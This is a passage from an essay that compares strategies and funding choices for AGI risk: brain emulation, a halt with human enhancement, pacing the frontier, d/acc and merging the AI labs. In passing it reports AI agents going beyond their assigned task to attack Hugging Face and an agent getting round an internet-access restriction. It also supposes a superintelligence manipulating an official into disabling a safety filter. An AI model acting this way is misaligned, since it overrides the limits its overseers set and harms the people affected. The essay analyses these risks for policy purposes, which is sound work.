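or three in a million. A smaller grant does more per dollar. The memo estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much time for a tenth of the money, while $1 billion would save only 0.5 months because such a small field couldn't spend it well.

Reducing extinction risk by three in a million saves about 25,000 expected lives across 8.2 billion people, at $4,000 per life, which is roughly what the best health charities achieve. So the memo's conclusion that the money is "probably not cost-effective" means that other ways of reducing extinction risk would probably do better.

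The stronger objection is that, by the memo's own estimate, the same grant would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days. If an extra year of preparation for AGI reduces the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days raises it by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. The grant breaks even if a year of preparation reduces the risk by about 0.14 percentage points, so anyone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that time helps more than this should expect the grant to do slight harm.

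The benefit is small mainly because of two assumptions. The first is that there is only a combined 1% chance that emulations are useful and a halt happens. Putting each probability at 30% would multiply the benefit by nine, enough to outweigh the 0.8 days. The second is that the halt begins only after AI can finish the research within a year, so almost nothing people do beforehand matters.

If a halt began before AGI, emulation might take 30 years, and $100 million, which is between one and five years of the field's current spending, might bring it forward by two years. The formula then gives a maximum of 24 months ÷ (2.718 × 360 months), or about 2.5%, nearly three times the original figure. Speed matters less if the halt is very stable and somebody else would pay for the research, because emulation would then arrive in time without the grant. If nobody else would pay, the grant might determine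 whether anyone builds an emulation at all.

Much larger spending helps, though with diminishing returns. If $10 billion spent in advance on microscopes and experiments cut the wait after AGI from 12 months to 6, the chance of finishing in time during a halt that lasts a year on average would rise from 37% to 61%. Per dollar, that is only about a quarter as good as the $100 million grant at the same collapse rate. Spending on the scale of the AI industry could also bring emulation close enough to AGI to compete with it, an effect the model leaves out.

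### Building AGI quickly

People who want AGI soon mostly appeal to its benefits. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, also opposes slowing AI down. Barnett still considers himself an effective altruist, someone who tries to use evidence to do the most good, but he complains that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value in that movement even though the case for it depends on doubtful factual claims.

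About 60 million people die each year, or 0.73% of the world's 8.2 billion. Even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile for people now alive if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If AGI prevented only a third of deaths, the threshold would be about 0.24 points. These estimates treat all deaths as equally bad, which probably favours speed, since extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them.

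The case for speeding up AGI development depends on how much risk a delay would remove. It is strong if the total risk is 0.4%, because a delay could then lower the risk by at most 0.4 percentage points. It is weak for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point. Even people who favour speed have little reason to donate to AGI development, because companies already spend so much on it.

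### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two main reasons, which are that AI has begun to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He thought that more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months, and that even an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the danger.

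He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

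Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk endorsed the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's main worries, because companies use unreleased models to develop the next ones, and the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test, not from a product OpenAI had sold.

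Governments were less welcoming of the proposed slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Beijing some reason to think so, since he also wants tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions might make American companies more willing to slow down, but they make an agreement with China harder to reach.

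The companies also have a lot of money at stake. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability can help justify further investment.

Some companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused training meant for products for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI after an agent got round a restriction on internet access. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, while Amodei wants a year or two. A company that stopped for that long on its own would probably lose its lead.

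Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation. It argues that the risk of building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and so is not fixed. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that a careful company can build AI safely. Still, the 2026 incidents involved tests that companies had failed to isolate, and better isolation is a fairly ordinary engineering problem.

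Outside money is useful here because evaluators who depend on an AI company for their income are less independent. A foundation could train and pay evaluators, and develop ways to check that a company is keeping to an agreed limit. This would be a local strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, and the evaluators would be useful even if the wider agreements failed.

### Halting AI and enhancing people

Yudkowsky now favours the kind of strategy he once considered the hardest. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for a worldwide halt to developing more capable AI. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and ban research into more efficient methods. They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve alignment.

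The reason for the ban on research is that algorithms improve quickly. If they keep improving 2.8x a year, eight chips could in five years do what takes about 1,400 today, so a limit on chips alone would soon stop working. But a ban on research would be harder to enforce, because governments can find data centres much more easily than mathematicians with new ideas.

The halt would also have to last about 35 years if researchers born through iterated embryo selection start work in the early 2060s. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 49% chance of lasting that long. At 5% a year, the chance falls to 17%. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century, but several countries have still acquired them.

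This proposal is the most sensible one for a funder who thinks today's researchers have almost no chance of aligning AGI, even with an extra year or two. That funder could divide the money between campaigning for a halt and research on lab-grown eggs. The research is much cheaper and needs no political agreement, but its usefulness depends on the campaign.

### Defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" chiefly for "defensive", though he also uses it for "decentralised" and "democratic". He accepts that delaying technology is very costly, and wants people to speed up whatever makes attack harder in general:

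- cleaner indoor air, better tests and faster vaccines, to protect against engineered diseases;
- secure software and hardware, to protect against hacking;
- tools that help people judge what is true without relying on a central authority;
- sturdier supplies of food and energy, to help people survive a disaster.

Most of this work would be useful no matter who builds AGI, or even if nobody does. Better ventilation, for example, would also prevent ordinary illness. If $1 billion spent on software security cut the chance of a $300 billion attack by one percentage point, it would save $3 billion on average. These projects also don't need unanimous agreement, so d/acc fits Yudkowsky's 2008 advice rather well.

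Defence works better against people misusing AI than against a superintelligence trying to get round it. For example, a superintelligence could persuade an official to switch off a filter that stops viruses. Buterin has acknowledged that defensive technology may not be ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency. Chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could withhold it only from everyone at once.

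Buterin also hopes that people will keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers more closely. This part of the proposal is the least useful guide to funding, because private investors already fund brain implants.

### One AGI project or several

Anyone trying to slow or secure AGI development has to consider how many laboratories should develop AGI. A government could merge the leading ones, as a supporter of the Manhattan Project proposal might want, or leave them separate under common rules.

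Competition encourages carelessness. A single project would end competition among the companies that merged, but it might also provoke China, as critics of the Manhattan Project proposal warned. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled such a race mathematically, assuming that teams gain speed by taking less care. In their model, the danger generally rises with the number of teams. It also rises when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind is tempted to cut corners. If that is right, evaluators should publish what they learn about a company's safety practices but be careful about revealing how capable its next model is.

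A single project is easier to guard because it has fewer buildings, networks and staff. If five laboratories each have a 10% chance a year of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single project would be safer even if it attracted twice as much effort from spies and had a 20% chance of theft. But a successful thief would get the combined work of all five.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. If the risks are independent, five laboratories would each have to keep their risk of catastrophe to about 2% to be as safe together as one project with a 10% risk. The risks probably aren't independent, because the leading laboratories use similar methods. If those methods share a flaw, merging the laboratories would do little to remove it.

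The best reason to keep several laboratories is to avoid concentrating power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies are themselves a serious risk, since they control large data centres, know most about using the models, and can influence huge numbers of people. A merged project would have all of that power, with no rival to check it. The public may share this worry. Buterin asked his followers whether they would prefer a monopoly on a dangerous technology or a ten-year delay for everyone. He ran the poll on three platforms with three different monopolists, and the delay won every time. His followers are not a random sample, since many of them like decentralised technology.

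Bostrom was more worried that several powerful groups would keep competing after superintelligence arrives. His concern is reasonable if competition would force everyone to abandon caution, but it assumes that whoever wins will use the power well. A few laboratories with the same binding limits and outside evaluators in each seem better than a single project, because they keep some check on power while reducing the pressure to race. If the companies can't agree on limits and governments won't impose them, the case for merging into one project is stronger.

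### Work that companies neglect

Private companies already pay for AGI and some safety research, so outside funders can do the most good by funding work those companies would leave undone. To find such work, Delaney and colleagues categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% about understanding how models work internally, both of which can also help a company's products or reputation. Only one paper was about deliberately building small examples of misaligned AI, two were about designs that are safe from the start, and none were about the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected all three areas to progress slowly without outside money.

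Two years later, part of that forecast looks out of date. Anthropic has published much more on misaligned models, and after a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has an obvious reason to study how agents behave in groups. Designs that are safe from the start still look neglected, because a company with a profitable method has little reason to pay for a replacement. Research on such designs could also use people trained in mathematics rather than machine learning.

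The table matches allocations to different beliefs. "Spillover" means the extent to which brain research would help AI companies before it produced an emulation.

| When AGI arrives | How hard alignment is | Spillover | Where extra money and people should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about ten years | Fairly easy | Large or small | Defences against misuse, and limits on the power of AI companies |
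| Within about ten years | Hard, but more time would help | Large or small | Outside evaluators, ways to verify a slowdown, and neglected alignment research |
| Within about ten years | Almost impossible for today's researchers | Large | A campaign for a halt, with research on lab-grown eggs in case it succeeds |
| Within about ten years | Almost impossible for today's researchers | Small | The same, plus preparatory work on emulation |
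| After about 2050 | Fairly easy | Large or small | Defensive technologies and better institutions |
| After about 2050 | Hard | Large | Human enhancement, long-term alignment research, and mapping of the brain's innate drives |
| After about 2050 | Hard | Small | A large emulation programme alongside human enhancement |
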